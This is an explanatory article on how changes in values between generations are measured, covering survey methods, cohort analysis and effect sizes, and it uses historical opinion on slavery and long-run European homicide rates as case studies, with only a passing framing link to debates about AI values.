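# How far values have changed between generations: the evidence from surveys and historical records

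## How can a change in values between generations be measured?

Generational value change is the difference in what people born at different times think is important, right or acceptable. Many adults in rich democracies now hold views on marriage, religion, race and the upbringing of children that few of their great-grandparents shared. Sociologists, psychologists and historians estimate the size of such differences from opinion surveys, counts of what people do, and what earlier generations wrote.

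The size of the change in values between generations matters for an argument about artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that AI systems with unfamiliar values would only depart from our values as every human generation has departed from those of the one before it. Others expect the errors in such systems' values to be much larger than that. Judging between these views requires knowing how much human values usually change from one generation to the next.

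### Values, attitudes, norms and behaviour

A value is a general, lasting idea of what matters, such as honesty or freedom, that guides many particular judgments. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as interracial marriage. A norm is a group's shared rule about conduct, and behaviour is what people do. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory of ten basic values is the most widely used in the field, writes that values "transcend specific actions and situations", whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific ones. A woman may value equality, approve of interracial marriage, live in a town whose norm is to shun mixed couples, and marry a man of her own race. Any one of these could change without the others changing.

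Most survey questions measure attitudes, which can change a lot without an equally large change in values. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, recounts the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that an attitude is a set of beliefs, some about facts and some about what is desirable. A father who stops approving of smacking because he has read that it harms children may care about their welfare just as much as before. Two people can also both prize loyalty but disagree about what it requires, so a steady score on "loyalty" could hide considerable change in what people think loyalty requires.

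In Schwartz's theory, people rank their values by importance and use the ranking to decide when values conflict. A change in values, on this view, is mostly a change in ranking. Security might move up and pleasure down, for example, but few people would discard either. Steinert reports that studies of value change usually find that when one value becomes more important, the values opposed to it become less so.

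### What the records hold and what they miss

Repeated surveys are the most direct evidence. George Gallup's firm began polling Americans in the mid-1930s and has the oldest long series of questions on many moral topics, though its early samples contained too few women, Black people and poor people. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has surveyed American adults for the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and about every second year since. It generally keeps the wording of old questions the same, so that a change in the answers is more likely to reflect a change in opinion.

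The World Values Survey (WVS) covers far more of the world over a shorter time. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has had more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981. In the latest complete round, from 2017 to 2022, the WVS and its sister project, the European Values Study, together interviewed over 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. The next wave began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies in *World Values Survey*.

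Social desirability bias, the tendency to give interviewers the answer that seems respectable, especially distorts survey measurements of change because what counts as respectable also changes. Suppose that 30% of a population privately disapprove of mixed marriages in both 1970 and 2000. If all of them admit it in 1970 but a third of them hide it in 2000, the survey will show a ten-point fall even though private opinion has not changed. The fall reflects a real change in the norm about what people may say.

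The way people take a survey also affects their answers. GSS interviews were mainly face to face until 2018. The survey moved to the web in 2021 because of the pandemic, and since 2022 it has combined face-to-face interviews, web forms and telephone. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers to 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024 with those from 2016–2018. On 70% of the questions, interview and telephone answers were closer to the earlier results than web answers were. The pattern remained after adjustment for differences between the people who chose each method. People may answer more candidly on the web, which could explain the pattern, but the comparison does not establish this. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC asks researchers to warn readers that apparent changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may come from the new methods. Falling response rates,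 which NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) describes as a worldwide trend, are another difficulty. NORC now weights its samples to match census figures for age, race, education and region, but weighting cannot correct for people who refuse surveys because of the opinions the survey is meant to measure.

Behavioural statistics, such as counts of homicides, church attendance or interracial marriages, don't depend on what people will admit, and some go back centuries. But behaviour has many causes besides values. Better surgery lowers the homicide rate even if people are just as violent, reliable contraception changes sexual behaviour even among people whose opinions stay the same, and the number of interracial marriages depends partly on who lives near whom.

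For most of history, the only evidence of what people thought is what they wrote, such as laws, sermons, diaries, newspapers and books. Researchers can now search millions of these documents. Steinert cites a 2013 study in which the psychologist Patricia Greenfield used Google's scanned books to chart how often particular words appeared between 1800 and 2000. But the people who wrote books in 1800 were few, literate and mostly male. The mix of books that publishers print and libraries keep has also changed, so a word may become more common because novels or textbooks did. Documents can prove that somebody held an opinion, but they are much weaker evidence of what share of the population held it.

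### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey in 2020 finds that 60% of thirty-year-olds approve of some practice but only 30% of seventy-year-olds do. The older people may have grown less approving as they aged, which would be an age effect. Or they may have held the same views since their youth, which would be a cohort effect (a cohort is the people born in the same span of years). A war, a recession or a public campaign can also change the views of people of all ages at once, which is called a period effect.

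A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and cohort. Everyone who was seventy in 2020 was born around 1950, so a comparison of age groups is also a comparison of cohorts. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, express this in symbols. Let α be the effect of being one year older, π the effect of the survey taking place one year later, and γ the effect of being born one year later. A single survey yields only the difference α − γ. In the invented case, approval falls by 30 points over 40 years of age, so α − γ = −0.75 points a year. Either ageing alone (α = −0.75, γ = 0) or cohort alone (α = 0, γ = 0.75) would fit this result. If ageing is the whole cause, the young people of 2020 will come to think as their grandparents do and opinion in the country will stay as it is, whereas if cohort is the whole cause, the country is moving towards a different majority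 view.

Repeating the survey for decades helps a great deal but does not fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Adding any number to the age effect, subtracting it from the period effect and adding it to the cohort effect leaves the predicted answers unchanged. If a cohort's approval holds steady for thirty years, its members may never have changed, or, in principle, ageing may have pushed them one way while the times pushed them back at the same rate. Fosse and Winship point out that this ambiguity affects only the straight-line part of each effect, so a sudden jump among all ages in a single year is still visible. To separate the straight-line parts, researchers have to bring in assumptions from outside the data, for instance that ageing does not make people more approving.

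In 1970, surveys in six West European countries asked people which goals mattered most to them. "Materialists" chose goals such as order and stable prices, while "post-materialists" chose goals such as free speech and more say at work. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008) reports that materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those born after the Second World War. This gap alone could not show whether the generations differed or people became more materialist with age. Over the next 35 years, the cohorts' values shifted with economic conditions, especially inflation, but the cohorts did not become more materialist as they aged, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they had begun. By 2006, a four-to-one materialist majority across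 the six countries had disappeared. It is still arithmetically possible that ageing made people more materialist and changing conditions exactly offset this, but the two effects would have had to cancel out for 35 years.

Popular talk of Millennials and Gen Z often skips this step and compares today's young people with today's old people. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation long prominent in generational research, revised its approach in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the changes included using more historical data, to compare generations more soundly, and allowing for period effects.

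### Cohort replacement and within-cohort change

A population's average opinion can change because individuals change their minds, or because older cohorts die and younger ones with different views take their place. The second process is called cohort replacement. The demographer Norman Ryder pointed out in 1965 that it can transform a society even if no individual changes their opinion.

In each of two hypothetical countries, adults aged 21 to 80 fall into three cohorts of equal size. In both countries, the share of adults who accept divorce rises from 40% in 1980 to 60% in 2000.

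| Born | Country A, 1980 | Country A, 2000 | Country B, 1980 | Country B, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1919 | 20% | – | 40% | – |
| 1920–1939 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 1940–1959 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 1960–1979 | – | 80% | – | 60% |
| All adults | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

In country A, the surviving cohorts did not change their views, so the whole rise comes from cohort replacement. In country B, acceptance rose by 20 points within the surviving cohorts and the newer cohorts agree with them, so the rise is within-cohort change. The national totals are identical, but country A's oldest and youngest cohorts are 60 points apart, three times the change in its average, while young and old in country B agree in both years. Acceptance in country A would rise to 80% by 2040 even if each new cohort only matched the one born in 1960–1979, whereas country B's figures do not imply any further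 change.

In real countries, replacement and within-cohort change happen together. If country A's surviving cohorts had each gained 10 points and the newcomers had arrived at 90%, the average would have reached 70%, with 20 points of the rise due to replacement and 10 to within-cohort change. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, estimate the share of each by fitting two statistical models to the same answers. The first predicts a person's opinion from year of birth alone, and the second also allows each cohort's opinions to change over time. If the second predicts barely better than the first, replacement accounts for most of the change. They find that the balance varies by topic. This comparison does not require separating age effects from period effects, because within-cohort change includes both.

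Interviewing the same people again shows directly who has changed, which interviewing new people each time cannot do, but it covers a shorter period. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey 2023) describes panels from the General Social Survey that followed each group for only four years, whereas the survey's repeated samples of new people span roughly half a century.

### Percentage points, standard deviations and overlap

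The simplest measure of a change is the difference in percentage points. It needs no assumptions, but it depends heavily on how demanding the question is. Suppose that opinion follows a bell curve and that everyone becomes more tolerant by one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. Agreement with a moderate question that splits the population near the middle might rise from 31% to 69%, a gain of 38 points. The same shift in the same people might raise agreement with a very demanding question from 2% to 16%, a gain of 14 points.

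Where people answer on a scale, researchers can divide the change in the average by the SD. If the average on a ten-point scale rises from 4 to 6 and the SD is 2.5, the shift is 0.8 SD. Ventura-León (2018), in *Otras formas de entender la d de Cohen*, translates such figures into more intuitive ones, assuming two bell curves of equal width:

| Shift | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random member of the later group scores higher than one of the earlier group | Share of the earlier group below the later group's average |
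|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 SD | 80% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.8 SD | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| 1.2 SD | 55% | 80% | 88% |
| 2.0 SD | 32% | 92% | 98% |
| 3.0 SD | 13% | 98% | 99.9% |

The statistician Jacob Cohen's convention classes a difference of 0.8 SD as "large", but the two curves still share more than two-thirds of their area. If we pair people at random from the two groups, the person from the earlier group scores higher in 29 of 100 pairs. Ventura-León stresses that Cohen's labels are arbitrary, and Cohen himself warned against relying on them. The size of an SD also depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. The same two-point rise would be 2 SD in a society where the SD was 1 point.

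Many of the longest series offer only a yes or a no, and for these researchers can estimate a latent shift: the change between two percentages expressed in SDs, on the assumption that a bell curve of opinion lies beneath the answers. People to one side of a threshold say yes, and the curve slides past the threshold as opinion moves. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, set out the formula for school test results, where the threshold is a pass mark:

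latent shift = Φ⁻¹(later share) − Φ⁻¹(earlier share)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If support rises from 27% to 71%, the positions are −0.61 and 0.55, so the latent shift is about 1.2 SD. By the table above, a random person from the later population would then be more favourable than one from the earlier population about 80% of the time.

The formula gives wrong results if the spread of opinion changes. Suppose a population polarises, so that its SD doubles but its average stays the same. The formula would give a latent shift of +0.5 for a question with its threshold one original SD above the average, where agreement would rise from 16% to 31%, and −0.5 for a question with its threshold one original SD below, where agreement would fall from 84% to 69%. When Ho and Reardon applied the formula to real data from American school tests, the results still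 depended substantially on which pass mark they used.

The estimate also becomes unstable near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 51% is a latent shift of 0.03 SD, but a rise from 98% to 99% is a shift of 0.27 SD, and a few careless or joking respondents can produce it. Latent shifts that begin or end within a few points of 0% or 100% need wide margins of error.

Changing a question's wording creates a different problem, because it changes how strongly people must approve of something before they agree with the statement. More people will agree that a child "sometimes needs a good smack" than that "hitting children is acceptable", so a series that switches from the first to the second will show a fall in approval even if no parent has changed their mind. NORC therefore tells users of the GSS to read the exact question in the codebook and not rely on the short labels in the data file. Keeping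 the wording identical only partly solves the problem, since the words may mean something else to people born fifty years later.

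## How did written opinion on slavery change before and after abolition?

No polls measured British or American opinion on slavery while it was legal in those countries. American emancipation came in 1865, seventy years before George Gallup's first surveys. Historians instead read treatises, laws, sermons and speeches. These texts seldom show how many people shared an opinion, but counts of petitions give some indication for Britain after 1787.

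### Opinion before 1700

The best-known ancient defence of slavery is in Aristotle's *Politics*, from the fourth century BCE. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. According to House Divided's *Aristotle on Slavery*, he believed that such people had strong bodies but lacked rational thought, so that a master's rule would benefit both sides. Early in the *Politics*, he responds to people who held that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He doesn't name them, and almost nothing they wrote survives. People therefore rejected slavery in principle at least as early as the first systematic defence of it, but nobody can tell how many did.

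Roman lawyers called slavery contrary to nature but accepted it as law. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law* reproduces passages from the *Digest*, a collection of legal writing issued by the emperor Justinian in 533. One jurist wrote that everyone was born free under natural law, and that slavery came later through the "law of nations", the rules that jurists took to be common to all peoples. Another wrote that civil law did not treat slaves as persons, although natural law regarded all men as equal. Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook for law students available online from the University of Oregon, traces slavery to war and captivity and calls it contrary to the law of nature. None of these lawyers concluded that Rome should free its slaves, and much of the *Digest* concerns how to buy, sell and free them. If a survey had asked Roman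 jurists whether slavery was contrary to nature, their answers would have looked like those of abolitionists.

Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, went further in a sermon of about 380 on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker lists slaves among his possessions. In a passage reprinted in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* (Pearse, 2019), Gregory asks what price could buy a being made in the likeness of God. Hart (2009), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, writes that no other known ancient text, whether Christian, Jewish or pagan, condemns slavery so fiercely. But Huffmaster (2019) points out that Gregory did not call for abolition or clearly order his hearers to free their slaves at once, and the historian Susanna Elm has argued that he owned slaves himself. A few decades later, Augustine took a much more influential view, explaining slavery as a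 consequence of human sin, which made it regrettable but legitimate.

In 1688 four German Quakers, members of the Protestant Society of Friends, wrote to their local meeting in Germantown, Pennsylvania, to object to slave-owning by fellow Quakers. The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* describes it as the first protest of its kind in Britain's North American colonies. In the transcription *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, the four men begin by asking whether any reader would want to be sold as a slave for life. They write that sailors dread capture by Turks, and that Christians who hold stolen Africans behave worse than Turks do. Later, in the edited text in Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026), they ask whether the enslaved don't have as much right to fight for their freedom as owners have to keep them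 enslaved.

The local meeting passed the letter to a regional meeting, which judged the matter too weighty to decide and sent it on to the yearly meeting, according to the minutes that ExplorePAHistory reproduces. The yearly meeting declined to give a judgment. Philadelphia's Quakers were one of the first religious bodies to turn against slavery, but they did not start expelling slave-owners until 1776. That was 88 years, or about three generations, after the letter had clearly argued the case.

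### The British petitions

In 1787 a dozen men in London, most of them Quakers, founded a society to end the slave trade, the shipping of captive Africans to the Americas. They and their allies relied heavily on petitions, signed requests to Parliament that people could make whether or not they had the vote. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, follows the campaigns up to 1838 and supplies most of these figures:

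| Campaign | Petitions against the trade or slavery | Signatures | Usual demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | over 100 | no national count | an inquiry into the slave trade, or its regulation or abolition |
| 1792 | 519 | perhaps 390,000 | abolition of the slave trade |
| 1814 | – | 750,000 | that France should not revive its slave trade |
| 1830–31 | 5,484 | no national count | abolition of slavery in the colonies |
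| 1833 | 5,020 | nearly 1.25 million | immediate emancipation |

The signature total for 1833 comes from that July's *Monthly Repository*, a Unitarian magazine now in the digital archive NCSE. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated the 1792 total by scaling up signature counts from only 44 of the 519 petitions, mostly found in newspapers. Jones thinks the result may be a little high, because newspapers reported on large towns more than on villages. Glasgow raised over 13,000 names and the small town of Bridgnorth about 150.

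Great Britain had about 10.5 million people at the census of 1801. If a quarter were adult men, 390,000 signatures would represent about 15% of them. The share was far higher in Manchester. Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery* puts the city's first petition at 10,639 names, more than a fifth of its population. Women did not sign, so most of the city's men must have, if the names were genuine. By 1833, 1.25 million signatures would represent about 15% of British adults of both sexes, if nobody signed twice. The other 85% may have disagreed, not cared, or never seen a petition.

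These numbers show that hostility to slavery had spread far beyond a few pamphleteers. They are a much weaker measure of how much opinion changed between 1788 and 1833, because petitioning on all subjects grew enormously and new groups of people began to sign. Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, count 144 public petitions to the House of Commons in 1801 and 18,056 in 1841, while the population grew by only 76%. Women organised no petitions of their own in 1792, but in 1833 they collected 187,157 names on a single petition in ten days.

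The totals also depended on how hard the campaigners worked. By the National Library of Scotland's count, Scotland sent 185 of the 519 petitions of 1792. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* credits this largely to William Dickson, who toured the country for three months on behalf of the London society. In 1833 the *Monthly Repository*'s writer, himself an opponent of slavery, also doubted that the number of petitions showed the strength of public feeling. Slavery had attracted more petitions than any other topic that year, but they averaged only 263 names each, about the size of a chapel congregation, while petitions against the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, averaged 1,130. He took the high average as a sign of strong public feeling, and the many small petitions as a sign of good organisation. His test is crude, since there were only 16 petitions against the Corn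 Laws, but it does give a reason not to read the totals as a poll.

Campaigning could also stop without a change in opinion. After Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, popular movements came under suspicion and the abolition campaign collapsed. Presumably few of the people who had signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792 had come to approve of it by 1794.

The petitions' demands also changed, so signatures from different years do not measure support for the same thing. In 1788 the petitioners of Wakefield wanted the slave trade regulated and "in due time" abolished, while the City of London's council asked only for an inquiry. The 1814 petitions concerned France's slave trade, not Britain's. *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey's study of the port of Plymouth, describes the 1814 campaign as the movement's safest and most conservative, with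 a demand that even Caribbean slave-owners could support. Signers in 1833 made a much stronger commitment, asking Parliament to free hundreds of thousands of people immediately.

### Parliament and the price of emancipation

Votes in Parliament were also sensitive to wording. In 1791 the Commons rejected immediate abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. A year later, after a large petition campaign, it voted 230 to 85 for a motion with the word "gradual" added, but the Lords stalled it. In 1807 the Commons backed immediate abolition of the trade by 283 to 16, and the bill became law that year. Support for immediate abolition among those voting had risen from 35% to 95% in sixteen years, a latent shift of about 2 SD. But MPs are not a sample of the public, and in 1807 the government favoured the bill and many opponents stayed away.

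Slavery itself continued in the colonies, and Dumas (2012) describes Britons who defended it in published books, petitions and speeches in Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*, both sides sent petitions during the campaign of 1788. The balance had shifted by the election of 1832, for which Jones cites estimates of about 200 MPs favourable to immediate emancipation and some twenty tied to the West Indian planters.

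The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 took effect in 1834 and freed 800,000 people, according to UPF's *Abolitionism Overview* (2022). Children under six became free at once. The rest had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until that system ended in 1838. The government first planned to lend the owners £15 million but eventually gave them £20 million, about £25 for each person freed. The freed people received nothing. Many provincial abolitionists objected to paying owners for giving up what they had no right to own, and the movement's leaders in London spent a month trying to persuade them to accept the payment. A majority in Parliament had come to think that slavery must end but still treated the owners' claim to property as valid.

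### The American defence of slavery

In the southern United States, published opinion moved the other way. Many slave-owners of the revolutionary generation had called slavery an evil, though they could not see how to end it. Thomas Jefferson wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God was just, but he owned slaves until he died. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good" for both races. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued in two books in the 1850s that slaves lived better than wage workers in England and the North, and that some form of slavery was the right condition for most labourers, including white ones.

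In his Cornerstone Speech of March 1861, Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the new Confederacy, said that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's day had believed slavery to be wrong in principle and against the laws of nature. He said they were mistaken because they assumed that the races were equal, and that the new government's cornerstone was the "truth" that the races were unequal.

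Calhoun was speaking in a debate about antislavery petitions, and the defence of slavery hardened as the attacks on it grew. *Petition from Citizens of New York*, on the US National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, links Southern whites' increasing outspokenness to abolitionist agitation. In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule" to set aside all antislavery petitions without discussion. According to Virginia Tech, women kept collecting names and by 1863 had added about three million signatures to such petitions, including repeat signatures by the same people.

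Within about two generations, Southern leaders went from publicly calling slavery a "necessary evil" to calling it a "positive good". It is harder to judge how far private belief changed. Slave owners who apologized for slavery in 1790 behaved much like those who defended it in 1850, and a man who called slavery an evil while living off it may only have been repeating what educated people expected to hear. After about 1830, most Southern states also punished people for circulating abolitionist writing, so the scarcity of dissent in Southern print is weak evidence of agreement. About three-quarters of free families in the slave states owned no slaves in 1860, and very few of them published anything.

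### After abolition

Former owners and colonial governments soon found other ways to compel people to work. British planters brought more than a million indentured labourers, most of them from India, to sugar colonies and elsewhere between the 1830s and the 1910s. The labourers signed contracts for a term of years and could go to prison for breaking them. After 1865, Southern states passed laws that let police arrest Black men for having no job, and then leased convicts to mines and plantations. France ended forced labour in its African colonies only in 1946. Governments that used these systems generally denied that they were slavery, a word that had become indefensible sooner than forced labour itself.

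Historical writing also lagged behind the law. Ulrich B. Phillips's *American Negro Slavery* (1918), which portrayed the plantation as a kind of school run by mostly kindly masters, was the standard account among white American historians for a generation. W. E. B. Du Bois attacked that tradition in the 1930s, but few white historians abandoned it until Kenneth Stampp published *The Peculiar Institution* in 1956. *Gone with the Wind*, which depicted contented slaves, was one of the most popular stories of the 1930s, both as a novel and as a film. Many of its readers and viewers seem to have thought that slavery had not been so bad, but a survey question about legalising slavery would not have detected this view, because few of them would have voted to bring it back.

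In 1926 members of the League of Nations agreed a convention that defined slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership. They promised to abolish it "progressively and as soon as possible" but set no date, and they allowed forced labour for public purposes. Ethiopia abolished slavery in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Oman in 1970. Mauritania did so in 1981, 148 years after the British act, and made slave-owning a crime only in 2007. No state now defends in law the right to own a person, although nearly every large society once did.

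Slavery has continued since the legal right to own slaves ended. The latest international estimate, from the International Labour Organization, the campaign group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, is that 49.6 million people, or about 6 in every 1,000, were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* divides the total into 27.6 million people in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The estimate is based partly on surveys of forced labour in 68 countries and of forced marriage in 75. Walk Free's *Global findings* still gave the same total in November 2026. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reported a significant rise over five years. The figure is not directly comparable with counts of enslaved people in 1800 because the modern definition is broader. Most wives whose families had forced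 them to marry would not have counted as slaves then.

### Whose opinions the documents leave out

Almost everyone quoted so far was a free, educated man. Even the petitions reveal little about ordinary signers, because nearly all the original sheets for this period are lost and clerks seldom recorded the number of signatures before 1833. Huzzey therefore studied the 45 men who called Plymouth's antislavery meetings in 1814, 1826 and 1828. They included bankers, doctors and clergymen, and lawyers made up nearly a quarter of the largest group. Few records of humbler supporters survive, though one mentions a maidservant from a nearby village who gave a few shillings to the cause around 1789. Huzzey and Miller add that some names on petitions were forged, and that people sometimes signed because an employer or neighbour expected it.

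Enslaved people left far fewer documents, and several American states made it a crime to teach them to write. Those who did publish clearly opposed slavery. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published his life story in London in 1789 and sold it on speaking tours. According to Zaeske's *What Can Women Do?*, enslaved people in America petitioned against slavery before the United States existed. In the 1820s, enslaved people in the British colonies took complaints against their owners to magistrates, and abolitionists in London used the case files.

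Revolts are also evidence of the opinions of enslaved people, who risked death by rebelling. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 ended with Haiti's independence in 1804, two years after France restored slavery in its colonies. As many as 60,000 people joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament passed the emancipation act.

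Including the enslaved alters the estimate of how much opinion changed. More than four-fifths of Jamaica's people around 1830 were slaves, as were 57% of South Carolina's in 1860. If a pollster could have questioned everyone in those places, most would probably have rejected their own enslavement at any date, and emancipation would look less like a change in opinion than like the majority getting its way. The large shift in the documents is mostly a shift among free people. Any collection of old books has the same bias toward free people, including those that researchers use to train language models.

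Still, people who rejected their own enslavement did not necessarily reject slavery itself. Freed slaves in Rome often bought slaves. The Maroons of Jamaica, communities descended from people who had escaped the plantations, signed treaties in 1739 that required them to return later runaways. Historians cannot count how many enslaved people opposed slavery for everyone.

### Did interests, feelings or events turn Britain against slavery?

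Historians disagree about why Britain acted when it did, and their explanations imply different amounts of change in values. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain acted out of economic interest. In his account, slave-grown sugar had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution, but by the late eighteenth century the sugar colonies were in decline and the new manufacturers had no reason to protect them. If Williams is right, British values may have changed little, because people who had never much liked slavery stopped profiting from it.

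Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) with trade figures. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade was as large around 1807 as it had been before the campaign began, so Parliament was damaging a profitable business. In later work he pointed out that the petitions came from artisans as well as merchants. His figures are strong evidence against the claim that abolition suited Britain's economic interests in 1807, but weaker evidence against the same claim about 1833, when the planters' position had worsened. Other historians have still linked abolition to capitalism, but without arguing that it was profitable. David Brion Davis, for instance, suggested that condemning slavery abroad helped employers to make wage labour at home look fair.

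Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades before 1787 without doing anything about it, so dislike alone cannot explain the abolition campaign. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the campaign to the American Revolution. Britons and colonists had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost the war, some Britons saw abolition as a way to restore the country's moral standing. Without that crisis, he argues, the movement might have come much later or not at all.

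Brown's account fits the long delay between the Germantown protest and any mass campaign better than the other two. It also implies that attitudes changed more slowly than the burst of activity after 1787 suggests, because much of the disapproval predated it. Huzzey cautions that evidence from a single town cannot show how much economic interest, slave revolts and moral concern each influenced MPs. All these accounts concern Britain and may not apply to Brazil, where slavery lasted until 1888.

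### A new value or a wider circle?

The Germantown Quakers took a rule that every Christian already professed, to treat others as one would wish to be treated, and insisted that it covered Africans. Much of the later argument against slavery had the same form. Eighteenth-century Britons sang that they "never will be slaves" while their ships carried slaves across the Atlantic, and abolitionists asked them to extend to others the freedom they demanded for themselves. This evidence suggests that the value of freedom stayed roughly constant while the set of people it protected grew. Stephens's case for slavery also fits this reading, since he upheld equality among white men but excluded Black people from it.

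The Roman jurists fit less easily because they already included everyone in the circle, at least by nature, but kept slavery because they ranked established law and property above natural freedom. To move from their position to an abolitionist's, a person would have to reverse that ranking but could do so without widening the circle. Fitzhugh fits even less well, because he was willing to extend bondage to white workers and rejected the idea that most people should be free. Factual beliefs also mattered. Someone who accepted Aristotle's claim that some people could not direct their own lives might support slavery out of concern for those people's welfare, and could stop supporting it on learning that the claim was false.

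The British evidence points to a mixture. Moral concern for enslaved people grew enough for Parliament to free 800,000 of them, but Parliament paid their owners, putting the owners' claim to property above the freed people's claim to wages for past work.

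## How much less violence do people commit and accept than in earlier centuries?

The British Parliament banned bull- and bear-baiting two years after it voted to free the slaves in the colonies. In the same decade, it abolished the death penalty for most capital crimes. Several writers treat such reforms and the end of slavery as parts of one long decline in violence.

The German sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) that since the Middle Ages, rulers had taken the use of force away from nobles, and trade had made people depend on more strangers. A man now risked more by losing his temper, so people learned self-control, first at royal courts and later in the rest of society. In 1981 the political scientist Ted Gurr plotted about thirty estimates of English homicide rates and drew a curve through them. The curve fell from about 20 killings a year per 100,000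 people in the later Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and 1 in the twentieth century.

The psychologist Steven Pinker extended the claim to almost every kind of violence, including war, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that governments, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy and better reasoning have led people to act more on their peaceful motives and less on their violent ones, without changing human nature.

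### Homicide in Europe since the thirteenth century

*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collects about 390 estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics existed. Historians worked these out from coroners' reports, court records of people accused of killing, and town registers of suspects who had fled or been banished. For later periods, the paper uses national figures from death certificates and the police. These figures begin in the 1750s in Sweden and after 1850 in most other countries.

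In 1278, royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides in the 25 years since their last visit, or about six a year. If the city had 40,000 inhabitants, the annual rate was about 15 per 100,000. Most of the killings began as quarrels, including two over games of chess.

The table shows the average of the available estimates for each region, in homicides per 100,000 people a year. Figures in brackets are based on fewer than five estimates.

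| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | (3) | – |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | (8) | 9 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
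| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Europe's average homicide rate was 32 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 11 in the seventeenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. England and the Low Countries seem to have become safer first. Scandinavia followed with a very rapid fall in the seventeenth century, and Italy caught up only after about 1850.

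The decline was uneven. The historian Randolph Roth argues in *AHSV Civilization Thesis*, a supplement to his book on American homicide, that western European homicide rates rose and fell between the thirteenth and early seventeenth centuries without declining overall. They peaked, probably at 30 to 50 per 100,000, in the decades of plague, famine and war after 1350. If Roth is right, most of the decline came in the two centuries after 1600, which does not fit well with a theory of slow improvement since the Middle Ages. England is a partial exception, because its rate was already down to 7 per 100,000 in the sixteenth century.

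Homicide rates were lowest around 1950, when the safest countries had 0.4 to 0.6 homicides per 100,000 people. Rates then rose in most of Europe until the early 1990s, even though better surgery was saving more of the wounded. Recorded assaults and robberies rose much faster. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner traces both the long fall before 1950 and the later rise mainly to violence between men in public places, and suggests that changing ideals of how to live may explain both.

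Homicide rates in western Europe have since fallen again. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* (2026) joins Eisner's later estimates to death-certificate data up to 2023, and Human Progress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries* puts the current rate at about 1 per 100,000. The United States followed a similar path at a higher level, rising from about 5 per 100,000 in 1960 to 10 in 1980 and falling back to about 5 in 2024.

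### How wrong could the old homicide rates be?

The population estimate is the least certain number in the London calculation. Some historians think the city had 80,000 people by 1300, and a population of that size in 1278 would halve the homicide rate to about 7 per 100,000, compared with about 1 today. Eisner can tolerate errors of this size because he is measuring a tenfold to fiftyfold fall.

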